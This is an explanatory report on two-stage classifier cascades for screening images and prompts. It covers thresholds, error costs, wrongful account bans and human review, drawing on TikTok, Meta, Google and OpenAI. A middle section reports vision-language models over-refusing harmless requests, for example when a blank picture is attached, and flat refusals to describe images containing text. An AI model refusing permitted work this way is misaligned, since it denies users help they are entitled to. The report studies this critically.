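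Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the rule on text prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Their cheap classifier was a probe on Gemini's internal activations, and their costly one was Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written instruction to classify the prompt. The combination made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. Adding the weaker classifier can reduce errors because the probe's result is used only when its score is extreme, and on those prompts it can be right where Flash is wrong.

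The paper also describes sending 8% of prompts to Flash. By the cost formula, this should cost at least 8%, or about one-twelfth, as much as running Flash on every prompt, unless the forwarded prompts are unusually short. The one-fiftieth figure presumably comes from a setting that forwards fewer prompts.

The width of the middle band affects both the cost of running the classifiers and the number of harmful images they miss. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) gives the example of a text filter with a threshold of 0.15. A margin of 0.05 on either side forwards only borderline inputs, those scoring from 0.10 to 0.20. A margin of 0.15 forwards everything scoring from 0 to 0.30, which is most of the traffic if most inputs are harmless and score near zero. The margin therefore has to fit the filter's own distribution of scores, and one copied from another filter can eliminate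 the savings. Where to put the thresholds also depends on the consequences of each kind of error, which the next section covers.

### Walmart's product photos

Retailers used cascades of image classifiers well before language models could classify images. *Image Matters* (Gandhi, Kokkula and colleagues, 2019) describes one that Walmart ran on a catalogue of hundreds of millions of products, many from outside sellers. It screened for nudity, assault rifles, and logos such as self-awarded "best seller" badges.

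The first stage identified the type of picture (a person, a book, a painting, a toy), without estimating whether it broke a rule, and sent it to the slower detectors suited to that type. For example, pictures of people went to the nudity detector and pictures of toys went to the weapon detector. Pictures that didn't belong to a risky type went to no detector. This saved a lot of computing, but it meant that violations could be found only where Walmart had thought to look. Walmart knew from studying a month of manual reviews that nudity turned up on carpets and CD covers. If a seller had put it on a type of product that nobody had thought of, the nudity detector would not have run. The paper doesn't report how many violations were missed this way.

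The slow detectors were accurate enough to justify using them. For logos, the team first retrained ordinary image classifiers, which caught a "Made in USA" badge on one product and missed it on another. To find out why, they pasted the badge that the classifier had caught onto a photo of a different product. The classifier missed it there, so it had apparently learned to recognise the product rather than the badge. An object detector, which searches the picture for the badge, had an F1 score twice as high as the classifiers'. It was among the slower detectors available, but this was acceptable because Walmart processed its images through queues and nobody was waiting for an answer.

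In the final step, Walmart's system removed an image and blocked the product if a detector flagged the image with high confidence. It sent low-confidence flags to manual reviewers, and sellers could appeal. This is also a two-threshold rule, with a person as the costly second check.

### TikTok's router and ranker

The best-documented recent cascade is TikTok's, described in *Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025). A cheap first stage, called the router, picks out the few videos that a costly multimodal language model, called the ranker, should see. The ranker handles hidden meaning and context better than older classifiers, but it is far too expensive to run on hundreds of millions of new videos a day.

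The router works a little like hash matching, comparing each new upload with a bank of "seed" videos that represent known risks. But it compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network assigns so that videos with similar content get similar numbers. An upload can therefore match a seed video if it shows the same kind of thing, even if the pictures aren't similar enough for a hash match.

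Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain the method behind it in *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation*. They trained their embedding models on 430 million videos, 230 million of which had detailed labels. The training pulls together videos with the same risk label, even if they look different, and pushes apart videos that look alike but have different labels. Seeds come from dense clusters of trending videos, past seeds that proved precise, and moderators who upload examples by hand. When a dangerous new trend appears, staff can cover it within a day by adding a few seeds, whereas retraining a classifier took about five days.

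This retrieval method found between 96% and 100% of the 486 videos in three live trends, while TikTok's existing classifier found about 1% to 2%. The comparison somewhat favors retrieval, since somebody had already noticed each trend and chosen seeds for it. It provides little evidence about how well retrieval finds violations that resemble no seed.

The ranker is LLaVA, an open vision-language model, in a version built on a language model with 7 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues trained it on 300,000 examples, split equally between general questions about pictures, video captions that pointed out possible violations, and moderation decisions. They drew the moderation examples from videos that had passed the router, so that these examples would match the difficult mixture the ranker would receive in use. Training took about 20 hours on eight A100 processors.

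A language model produces words, and a cascade needs a score. The team therefore had the model answer only "Yes" or "No" and read off the strength it gave to each answer before choosing. If those strengths are ℓ_Y and ℓ_N, the probability of a violation is

p = e^ℓ_Y ÷ (e^ℓ_Y + e^ℓ_N).

The operator can then set a threshold on p, as with any other classifier. The wording of the question mattered slightly. Asking about the specific problem and the overall verdict in separate questions worked better than asking about both in one prompt.

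For the offline test, annotators labelled 50,000 videos from the router's output. The best possible F1 was 61.3 for the trained ranker, 36.8 for a conventional classifier that used both pictures and text, and 31.3 for LLaVA without the extra training. So the general model did worse than the conventional classifier until it was trained for the task. Even if these videos are harder than average, an F1 of 61 is far from perfect.

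The live test covered 12 kinds of violation. The system acted on 41% more videos on average, with increases ranging from 22% to 66%, and its precision improved by 19%. Since it acted on more videos and did so more precisely, it must have caught more real violations, which makes this stronger evidence than the offline scores.

Neither test measures how many violations the router missed. The offline test used only videos that the router had forwarded, so violations that it dropped couldn't lower the score. The live test compared the new system with the old one and didn't count violations that both missed. Wang and colleagues list missed detections at the router as a limitation. If r₁ were 95%, overall recall would be close to the ranker's. If it were 60%, the system would miss at least two violations in five, but the published scores would be the same. To measure r₁, TikTok would have to label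 a random sample of the videos that the router discards. The sample would need to be very large because violations are so rare among those videos.

The figures for computation don't quite fit together either. The router removed 97.5% of traffic and forwarded the other 2.5%. According to the paper's abstract, the cascade uses 1.5% of the computation needed to run the language model on everything. By the formula, it should use at least 2.5%, plus the router's own computation. Perhaps the forwarded videos are shorter than average, or the two figures come from different periods. In either case, the cascade reduces computation by something like fortyfold or more.

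### When the costly model becomes cheap

A year later, ByteDance was running a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model on every video. Yang and colleagues put the cost at about $180 per million videos, compared with more than $3,000 for the commercial models they considered. Each H100 processor handles 5.7 videos a second, so a million videos take about 49 processor-hours.

The model writes a short caption for each video that mentions anything against the rules. Later stages reuse the caption and its embedding, so the compute-heavy step of processing the video happens only once. Smaller networks then decide which videos are risky, and a model with about a billion parameters makes the final decision on those. This is still a cascade, but its first stage is now about as large as the ranker that TikTok had reserved for 2.5% of traffic. In a simulation on production traffic, violating videos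 received 0.146% of views, down from 0.255% under the previous system. ByteDance also retired more than 1,000 separate classifiers.

Cascades exist because some classifiers cost more to run than others, and that price gap keeps changing. A company that designed its first stage around 2024 prices may be accepting misses it could now avoid. An input gate usually checks a single image rather than a series of video frames, so it should cost even less to run.

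### Two stages for a single image

Speed is the other reason for a cascade. *KidsNanny* (Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial child-safety filter whose first stage, an image classifier and an object detector, takes 11.7 milliseconds. The second stage runs when the first classifies the picture as unsafe or ambiguous, or when the picture contains writing. It extracts any writing and passes it, along with the names of the detected objects, to a text-only language model. Both stages together take 120 milliseconds.

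On 1,054 images from a public test of sexual content, the second stage changed the results very little. False alarms fell from 133 to 123, and recall rose from 89.0% to 89.3%, or two more images out of 683. A likely reason is that the language model doesn't receive the image, so it can't catch objects the detector missed or mislabeled.

The second stage helps much more when the danger is in the writing. In a subset of 44 images that tested this, the full system caught all 25 unsafe ones, though it also flagged 8 of the 19 safe ones. LlavaGuard, an open vision-language guard, caught 14 of the 25. The sample is very small, and the company tested its own product, but the results illustrate a good rule for forwarding images. KidsNanny forwards an image because it contains writing, which the first stage is known to handle badly, and doesn't rely on a low confidence score from the first stage,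 since a classifier that cannot read will often give a wrong answer with high confidence when shown a picture of text.

*SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard model with two modes, which the user selects by changing the prompt. The fast mode returns only a label and takes 65 milliseconds, while the other also explains the label and takes 313 milliseconds. An operator could run the fast mode on every image and the explaining mode on whatever it flags, but this would probably not reduce errors, since average accuracy was 89.1% in both modes on the six single-topic tests used to compare them. For a useful second opinion, the operator would need a model that makes different mistakes. The explanations would still help reviewers, or users who want to know why the system refused a picture.

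OpenAI's reasoning check for subjects such as biology and self-harm, called Safety Reasoner, is also the second stage of a cascade. Under the recall formula, a first stage needs high recall, and OpenAI describes the small classifiers that run before Safety Reasoner as high-recall. Even with this first stage, safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches. OpenAI based the open gpt-oss-safeguard models on Safety Reasoner, but they accept only text, so developers who want to copy this arrangement for pictures will need a different second stage.

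The second stage also makes mistakes. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which a model had to apply several policies to the same text and was counted as correct only if it got every one right. Safety Reasoner did this 52% of the time, and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model did it 46% of the time.

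### How long the user waits

Here are the reported times for checking one image. Researchers measured them on different hardware, so small differences mean little.

| Check | Time per image | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| KidsNanny, first stage | 12 ms | Panchal and colleagues |
| SafeVision, label only | 65 ms | Xu and colleagues |
| NVIDIA's compact guard, image with text | 76 ms | Singh and colleagues |
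| KidsNanny, both stages | 120 ms | Panchal and colleagues |
| SafeVision, with explanation | 313 ms | Xu and colleagues |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 1,136 ms | Panchal and colleagues |
| LlavaGuard, 34 billion parameters | 2,184 ms | Xu and colleagues |
| LlavaGuard, 7 billion parameters | 4,138 ms | Panchal and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | 5,011 ms | Xu and colleagues |

The larger LlavaGuard appears to be nearly twice as fast as the smaller one, which shows how much speed depends on the set-up. An operator should time a guard model on its own machines before ruling it out as too slow.

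The average wait in a cascade can be misleading. Suppose the first stage takes 20 milliseconds, the second takes one second, and 3% of images go on to the second. The average wait is 50 milliseconds, but 97% of images take 20 milliseconds and the other 3% take just over a second. In the earlier example, about two-thirds of the images in that 3% were acceptable, so most of the long waits affect users who did nothing wrong.

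The service can avoid much of this delay by starting the model before the gate has finished. If the gate needs 300 milliseconds and the model needs 500 to produce its first word, running them one after the other takes 800 milliseconds. If both start together and the service holds back the reply until the gate has finished, the user waits 500. The service wastes some computing on requests that it then refuses, but those are few. If the model can only write, this protects as well as running the gate first, because the user sees nothing until the image has passed. A model that can send emails or place orders must not do so until then. Hash matching against known CSAM should also finish before the model starts, because an operator has no reason to process an image that it already knows to be illegal, and matching takes little time.

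Screening with a probe has to overlap with the model's own processing. The probe in Kramár and colleagues' system takes little extra compute because it uses numbers that Gemini has computed while processing the prompt, so it can't classify the prompt until Gemini has processed it. The probe can still finish before Gemini generates any output.

Some companies let the reply begin while checking continues. Cunningham and colleagues' classifier first assesses the prompt alone, then re-examines the conversation in batches as the model writes, so it can stop a reply partway. OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner asynchronously, so the user doesn't wait for it, and intervenes afterwards if it finds something unsafe. Letting the reply begin before checking finishes is reasonable when harm builds up over a long conversation, but it works badly when the first sentence of the answer, or a single edited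 image, is harmful by itself.

Sometimes the second-stage check returns no result because a server is overloaded or the image is unusually large. The gate then has to let the request through or refuse it. In the earlier example of a million images, if 1% of the 30,000 second-stage checks timed out at random, the timeouts would affect 95 violating images and 205 acceptable ones. Letting all of them through would add about 86 misses to the existing 1,450, an increase of 6%. Refusing all of them would add about 200 false alarms to the existing 410, an increase of nearly half. Letting them through therefore looks better for ordinary risks.

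But timeouts may not stay random, because if a slow check ends in a pass, an attacker has a reason to slow the checks, for instance by sending enormous images or flooding the service. A safer rule is to use the first classifier's score when the second classifier fails. The gate then lets through images in the lower part of the uncertain band, where the output check still applies to them, and refuses the rest. For CSAM and other risks where one miss is very serious, the gate should refuse whenever a check hasn't finished. The message should then tell the user that the check failed, without accusing them of breaking a rule, so that someone with an innocent photo knows to send it again.

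## Where should the threshold lie, and what does each kind of error cost?

Violations are so rare in most traffic that even a good filter is usually wrong when it flags an image. Suppose one image in 10,000 breaks a rule, and a filter catches 95% of violations but also flags 1% of acceptable images. In a million images, it flags 95 of the 100 violations and 9,999 of the 999,900 acceptable images. Its precision, the share of flagged images that break a rule, is 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999), or just under 1%.

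In general, if b is the base rate, r the recall and a the share of acceptable images that the filter wrongly flags,

precision = b × r ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × a).

Catching all 100 violations would only raise precision from 0.94% to 0.99%. For half of its flags to be right, the filter would have to cut its false alarms from one acceptable image in 100 to about one in 10,500. Precision depends just as much on the base rate. If one image in 100 violated the rule, the same filter would have a precision of 49%, and on a test set in which half the images violate it, 99%. A vendor can therefore truthfully report 99% precision from such a test set even though 99% of the filter's flags will be wrong in use.

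The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, made a similar argument in 2022 against a European plan to scan private messages. The EU commissioner responsible for the plan had written that the scanners were "significantly above 90%" accurate, and EFF replied that scanning billions of messages would wrongly flag millions. EFF mistakenly treated 90% as a false positive rate, but its worry is sound if the figure means that scanners sort 90% of messages correctly, since a billion innocent messages could then produce 100 million false flags. If it means that 90% of flags are correct, only one flag in ten is wrong.

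Hash matching can have poor precision too. EFF cites figures from LinkedIn, which uses PhotoDNA. In the second half of 2021, 75 accounts were reported to EU authorities over matches with known CSAM, but manual review confirmed CSAM in only 31 cases. EFF also cites a Facebook study of 150 accounts reported for alleged CSAM, which judged that 75% had sent the images without malice, for example out of outrage or as a bad joke. So even a correct flag on an image can be poor evidence of the sender's intent.

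### When is it worth acting?

Whether a precision of 1% is tolerable depends on what the service does with the flagged images. Let p be the probability that an image violates the rule, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, because it does harm only if the image is acceptable. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

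p > F ÷ (F + M).

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the service should act when the probability of a violation is above 10%, but the threshold rises to 90% if a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss.

Most services can choose among several actions, so they need to compare each one with the next milder one. F is then the extra harm that the harsher action does to an innocent user, and M is the extra harm that it prevents if the violation is real. The table uses invented harm values for a classifier that looks for new CSAM, where one unit is the harm of refusing one innocent request.

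| Action, added to those above it | Extra harm if the image is acceptable (F) | Extra harm prevented if it violates (M) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the request | 1 | 99 | 1% |
| Send the image to a reviewer | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Suspend the account | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| Report the user to the authorities | 9,900 | 100 | 99% |

A wrong refusal wastes a minute or two of the user's time. A review takes staff time and shows a private picture to a stranger. A suspension can cut someone off from their work and friends, and a report can bring police to the user's home. OpenAI says in its child-safety figures for early 2025 that its reports to NCMEC may contain information about the user as well as the content, and that NCMEC passes them to law enforcement.

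The 10,094 flags in the first example have an average probability of 0.94%, which is slightly too low to justify a refusal at these costs. But some of those images will have much higher scores, and the service can treat them more harshly. If it used a single threshold of 1% for all four actions, it would report people to the police over images that were 98% likely to be innocent, while a single threshold of 99% would let the model answer requests that were 98% likely to violate.

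### Where the rule is weak

People disagree about how much harm each kind of error does, and the last row of the table is the most disputable. A report that rescues a child from abuse surely prevents more than 100 units of harm. If the average report on a real violation prevents 9,900 units, as much as a wrong report causes, the threshold falls from 99% to 50%. If it prevents ten times that, the threshold falls to 9%. Wrong reports also harm people other than the accused. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI wants to stop deepfakes from overwhelming child abuse tiplines* (2026), police and nonprofits are already finding it harder to keep up with the volume of material, so each wrong report may delay a real case.

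The rule also requires a probability, and a classifier's score often isn't one. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the images it scores at 0.8 are violations. Engineers usually train classifiers on data with a far higher share of violations than real traffic, which inflates the scores. Suppose half of the training images were violations. A score of 0.95 then means odds of 19 to 1 in the training data. In traffic where one image in 10,000 is a violation, the same score means odds of 19 to 9,999, or a probability of about 0.2%. To reach the 75% threshold for a suspension, the raw score would have to be above 0.9999. This correction also assumes that the violating and acceptable images in real traffic look like those in training, which may well be false.

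Finally, the rule adds up harms to different people as if one person bore them all. A false alarm mostly hurts the user, while a miss often hurts someone who has never used the service, such as the person in the picture. The company that sets the threshold bears little of either harm directly, and the harm it does suffer (bad publicity, lawsuits, lost customers) may be a poor guide to how much these people are hurt.

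### A photo for the doctor

In February 2021 a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's penis was swollen and took photos to track the problem. A nurse asked for pictures so that the doctor could review them before a video consultation. The New York Times reported the case in *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022), identifying the father only as Mark.

Google's software flagged the photos as child abuse, and the company disabled Mark's account and reported him without telling him. According to EFF, Google's employees also looked through all his family photos. He lost his Google phone plan and more than a decade of emails and pictures, including those of his son's first years. The police found that no crime had occurred. The Independent's *Google accused of sparking 10-month probe into innocent father* reports that their investigation lasted nearly ten months,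 though EFF says they cleared him quickly. Google refused to restore the account after Mark sent it the police's conclusion, and again after the newspaper contacted it. A father in Houston, who had also photographed his child's infection for a doctor, went through much the same thing within a day of Mark.

The flag was an understandable mistake, because such a picture doesn't show that a nurse asked for it. If Google had only blocked the photo, the error would have been a nuisance. Most of the harm came from the account closure and the report, which should have required much stronger evidence, and from Google's refusal to reverse the closure after the flag turned out to be wrong.

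Nobody outside Google knows how common such cases are. IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022) gives Google's 2021 totals as more than 600,000 reports and more than 270,000 disabled accounts. If 1% of those closures were mistaken, Google wrongly disabled more than 2,700 accounts.

### Wrongful bans in 2025 and 2026

In the summer of 2025, more than 500 people told the BBC that Meta had wrongly banned them from Instagram or Facebook, often for child sexual exploitation. BBC News' *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes several cases. A 21-year-old in Texas lost her account for over two weeks and wondered whether a picture of herself and a friend in bikini tops had triggered the ban. A former teacher in London lost his account in May. A human moderator apparently confirmed the ban in June, Instagram apologised and restored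 the account in July, and Meta banned him again within hours of the BBC asking about his case. A man with advanced lung cancer was cut off from his patient support groups for 12 days over an alleged breach of cybersecurity rules.

The complaints continued into 2026. Boston 25 News' *Back in Business* describes a quilt designer with nearly 30,000 followers who twice lost the account she used to sell patterns and had to explain the accusation to her customers. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office confirmed an increase in complaints about lock-outs. WRTV's *Indy restaurant owner says Meta wrongfully accused her of child exploitation* found similar complaints, from as far away as Taiwan, in US Federal Trade Commission files. When the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, asked for public comments on an account ban, it received more than 750 that met its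 terms. The Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) reports that many came from people who said Meta had banned them for child exploitation content they had never posted.

This evidence is mostly people's own accounts of their bans, and some who claim to be innocent won't be. It reveals little about the error rate, or about images in particular, since Meta did not tell the people in the BBC's report which post had broken the rules. But Meta frequently reversed bans when the BBC raised individual cases, which is hard to explain if the bans were sound. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway* (Wallace, 2026) reports that in the fall of 2026 Meta restricted the campaign of Brazil's president Lula, the No Kings protest coalition and a Florida candidate for the Senate, and blamed errors in its systems each time. According to *Meta’s AI moderation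 is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), ordinary users can often appeal only to more AI.

Schneider (2025), in *Instagram and Facebook can now disable accounts*, noticed that from July 2025 Meta could close an account for liking or saving child abuse content, where the earlier rules mentioned only restricting features. A like is weaker evidence than a post, because people tap things by accident, so by the cost rule it should normally lead to a milder penalty. The change can't have caused all the wrongful bans, because the London teacher had lost his account two months earlier.

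### What a miss costs

The Oversight Board's case also includes a formal finding about misses. An Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers had posted two pictures of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta did not review either threat promptly. The journalist complained to Meta employees she knew. They had the account reviewed, but Meta removed a different post that insulted her. It identified the threats and closed the account only after the employees escalated her complaints a second time. The Board found that the delay had exposed her to "intolerable risk for a prolonged period". She told the Board that the man behind the account had also stalked her offline, and that she had taken security measures that restricted her work and private life.

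Meta had already restricted the account ten times, seven of them for 30 days, but those restrictions only stopped the man from broadcasting live. The Board noted that Instagram had no penalty between these restrictions and a permanent ban. It suggested temporarily making accounts read-only, and thought a long but temporary suspension might sometimes suit even very serious violations.

A limit on the number of violations is also a threshold. As Emma Roth reported for The Verge, Meta's former head of safety and well-being testified that an account could commit 16 violations for prostitution and sexual solicitation and face suspension only at the 17th. The testimony appears in a court filing by school districts suing social media companies, so it is an allegation and no court has ruled on it. If it is accurate, uncertainty about whether the violations were real can hardly explain the limit.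 Even if each violation had a 50% chance of being a false alarm, the chance that all 16 were wrong would be about 1 in 65,000, provided the errors were independent. The limit makes sense only if the company thinks that closing accounts does great harm or that leaving them open does very little.

A missed abuse image can harm the people in it for years. The New York Times' *Child Abusers Run Rampant as Tech Companies Look the Other Way* (2019) describes two sisters whose father had posted pictures of their abuse ten years earlier, when they were 7 and 11. Both had changed their appearance because they were afraid of being recognised.

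Contacts and publicity reduced the harm from both kinds of error. The journalist got the threats removed because she knew people at Meta, and many banned users got their accounts back after a reporter called the press office. People without such help presumably suffer more harm, and the company hears less about it.

### What one image generator gave up for safety

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) shows how one company traded false alarms against misses when it launched image generation in ChatGPT in March 2025. As in the later ChatGPT Images 2.5, the chat model could refuse a request before the other checks ran on the prompt and the finished image. OpenAI tested the system with and without these refusals.

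| Test requests | Safe share, without → with refusals | Acceptable requests served, without → with refusals | Acceptable requests lost per unsafe image avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by outside testers trying to break the system | 0.955 → 0.971 | 0.941 → 0.856 | about 5 |
| Written by a model | 0.969 → 0.975 | 0.899 → 0.830 | about 12 |
| Based on real-world use | 0.929 → 0.932 | 0.996 → 0.993 | about 1 |

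(The last column is a rough calculation that assumes both shares cover the same number of requests.)

On the outside testers' requests, adding refusals cut the unsafe share from 4.5% to 2.9% but raised the share of acceptable requests that got no image from 5.9% to 14.4%. By the cost rule, this was worth doing if an unsafe image is more than about five times as bad as a wrong refusal. Most people would probably agree that a sexual image of a real person is that bad, but they might not agree about a cartoon with slightly too much blood.

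The exchange looked much milder on requests based on real use, presumably because fewer of them were borderline, but differences of 0.003 are too small to support a precise ratio. Strangely, the system was also less safe on these requests than on requests from people trying to break it, and the card doesn't explain why. The figures still show that one system can have very different exchange rates on different requests, so an operator needs to measure the rate on its own traffic.

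These results are out of date because OpenAI has since replaced this generator several times. Its cards for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and 2.5 don't report how often the system refuses acceptable requests (over-refusal), so outsiders can no longer see what the company gives up for safety.

The 2025 card also gives an example of a deliberately low threshold. At launch, OpenAI did not allow users to edit realistic photos of children, so a classifier checked every upload for children. OpenAI tuned it to label doubtful cases as "child". In a test, it found 97% of the children with a precision of 80%, which implies that about 270 of its roughly 1,350 "child" labels were wrong. A young-looking adult might therefore be unable to edit her own portrait, but that is a small harm compared with helping someone to alter a child's photo. So the low threshold seems right for blocking an edit, though it would be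 far too low for closing an account.

### Over-refusal in vision-language models

The VLM behind a gate also refuses some harmless requests. *The Uncontrolled Variable* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether merely attaching a picture makes a model refuse more. The researchers sent text requests to four commercial models, first alone and then with a plain white picture. The picture was the same each time, so it carried no information about the request. The table gives the share of harmless requests that each model refused, without and with the picture.

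| Model | Neutral requests | Harmless requests on sensitive topics |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% |

The blank picture cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded by 5 to 18 percentage points across models. But it raised the share of acceptable requests wrongly refused by 23 to 51 points on three of the four models, and acceptable requests normally outnumber harmful ones. If one sensitive request in 100 were harmful, the picture would prevent 5 to 18 harmful answers per 10,000 requests but cause at least 2,000 wrong refusals on each of those three models.

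Zhang and colleagues found that refusals also varied with the colour and size of the blank picture, which shouldn't matter to a model that treats attachments as a sign of risk. They could not directly test whether the extra refusals were justified because people attach pictures more often when they intend harm. Telling the models to ignore the picture removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase, though several open models showed no increase at all. All four commercial models now have successors, and the researchers did not test ordinary photographs, so the exact figures won't apply to current products. An operator should still measure how often its VLM refuses acceptable requests with the gate switched off. Otherwise it may loosen the gate to fix refusals that come from the model.

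Harmful material inside the picture raises a different problem. In *DUAL-Bench*, Ren, Nakov and Naseem (2025) asked 18 VLMs to describe images that contained written instructions for something harmful, such as making a bomb. Refusal rates ran from 3% for GPT-5 to 70% for GPT-4.1. The researchers wanted the model to describe the picture and warn about the text without repeating its details. The best model, GPT-5-Nano, did this 12.9% of the time. Its refusal rate was 14.5%, but the paper apparently counts these partial answers as refusals, so very few of its refusals were flat. Nearly all of GPT-4.1's were. A user who wants to know what is written on a leaflet that came through the door would get a description and a warning from a partial answer, but neither from a flat refusal.

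Methods of counting refusals can overstate how often a model refuses. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) used a standard detector that looks for phrases such as "I cannot", but also for "self-care" and "harm reduction", so it counts some helpful but careful answers as refusals. The paper therefore treats its refusal rates as upper limits. For image generators, *OVERT* (2025) offers 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories and a smaller set of harmful counterparts, so a tester can measure both over-refusal and the harmful prompts a model fails to refuse.

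### Warnings before bans

In November 2026 OpenAI introduced milder penalties for people who try to find child abuse material through ChatGPT. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), the user first sees a warning that explains the consequences and points to sources of help. OpenAI also removes the conversation and pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours, while specialist support stays available. Repeated violations may lead to longer restrictions, and eventually to closure of the account or a report to the authorities. (On the same day OpenAI released a CSAM classifier that, by its own estimate, flags about half as many images as its old one while finding roughly as many abusive ones.)

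OpenAI's 2025 card describes a much harsher response to a confirmed match with known CSAM, which was to reject the image, report it to NCMEC and ban the account. This difference fits the rule that the threshold should depend on how much harm each kind of error does. A confirmed match is strong evidence, whereas a suspicious request may come from a researcher, a worried parent or a victim. Being accused and losing ChatGPT for a day harms someone who did nothing wrong, but far less than a ban would, so OpenAI can act on weaker evidence than a ban would need. Victims are a particular concern, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have jointly commissioned guidance on how AI systems should respond when someone discloses abuse.

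Gradual penalties also give the service time to collect more evidence. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is an offender, and that the filter from the beginning of this section has a 95% chance of flagging each upload by an offender and a 1% chance of flagging each upload by anyone else. Each flag then multiplies the odds that the user is an offender by 0.95 ÷ 0.01 = 95. The probability is 0.9% if the user's first upload is flagged, 47% if the second is too, and 98.8% if the third is as well. With the invented costs in the earlier table, one flag would not quite justify a refusal, and three would justify a suspension but not quite a report.

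As with Apple's thirty matches, this works only if the errors are independent, but errors on Mark's repeated photos of the same swelling probably would not have been independent.

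## When does a person look, and what can human review do for a gate that must answer at once?

Human moderators review only a small part of what large platforms remove. Drecksler (2026), in *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*, reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the EU in the first half of 2026, and that software removed 94.1% of them without human review. TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. With so few moderators per upload, a platform has to choose carefully what they look at.

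A moderation system may send a case to a person because its score is uncertain, a user has reported it or filed an appeal, or there are signs that the item is dangerous or spreading fast. According to Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), software orders the review queue by severity, virality and the likelihood of a violation, with the most critical cases first.

Meta doesn't publish how it combines these three factors. One sensible way is to estimate how much harm an item will do while it waits:

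expected harm = p × (h₀ + h₁ × v).

Here p is the probability of a violation, v is the number of people who will see the item before a reviewer does, h₁ is the harm per viewer, and h₀ is the harm that doesn't depend on an audience. Suppose a possible suicide threat has p = 0.2, h₀ = 10,000 and almost no viewers. A gory clip has p = 0.6, h₀ = 0, h₁ = 0.05 and 50,000 expected viewers. The expected harm is 2,000 for the threat and 1,500 for the clip, so the threat goes first. If the clip is heading for a million viewers, its expected harm rises to 30,000 and it goes ahead of the threat. A platform might reasonably keep a separate queue for threats to life so that widely viewed clips can't delay their review.

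### What reviewers decide

Facebook's reviewers often specialise in a policy area and a region. Some have a tool that highlights slurs and the names of dangerous organisations, with pop-up definitions. The reviewer decides whether an item breaks a rule and, if so, marks which one. Meta uses that label to train its classifiers, and it can add the item to the list its matching software uses to find copies. One decision can remove thousands of posts, so Meta reviews an entry again if its figures are abnormal, such as an unusual number of successful appeals.

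Reviewers also check new software before it can act. Meta first runs a new classifier or matching tool on current posts and only records what it would have done, and reviewers judge those decisions. An AI company could test a new input gate the same way, since recording a decision doesn't delay the user.

Decisions get a second review through audits and appeals. Meta re-reviews random samples of decisions made by software and by people. Users can appeal when Facebook removes their post or leaves up a post they reported. In the first half of 2025, users made 1.94 million appeals about ordinary posts that they had reported and Facebook had left up, and Facebook removed about 190,000 items as a result. The company might never have found these itself. But a second review can repeat the first mistake, as when a human moderator confirmed the London teacher's ban.

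### Six months of removals on Facebook

Meta publishes these figures because the Digital Services Act (DSA), an EU law on online platforms, requires companies to report the error rate of their automated moderation, among other things (European Commission, *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*). The table covers ordinary Facebook posts in the EU from January to June 2025, excluding advertisements and Marketplace listings.

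| Rule | Posts removed | Removed by software | Appeals that succeeded | Removals reversed after appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity and sexual activity | 2,884,181 | 94% | 55% | 7.6% |
| Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity | 377,837 | 77% | 46% | 6.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 91% | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 49% | 12% | 2.5% |
| Violence and incitement | 682,851 | 11% | 16% | 2.8% |
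| All rules | 23,800,120 | 81% | 35% | 3.3% |

(The percentages are slightly rough, because some appeals concern posts that Facebook removed before January.)

Software made nearly all the removals for nudity, which is usually visible in the picture, but only a ninth of those for violence and incitement, where the meaning depends more on words and context. Spam accounted for almost half of all removals, and nearly all of those were automated. Excluding spam, the automated share falls from 81% to 66%.

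### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Facebook reversed 2.5% of its removals under each of two rules, cybersecurity and hateful conduct. But 94% of the cybersecurity appeals succeeded, compared with 12% of the hateful conduct appeals. The success rates differ because users appealed fewer than 3% of the cybersecurity removals but more than a fifth of the hateful conduct removals. Neither the reversal rate nor the appeal success rate measures how many removals were wrong.

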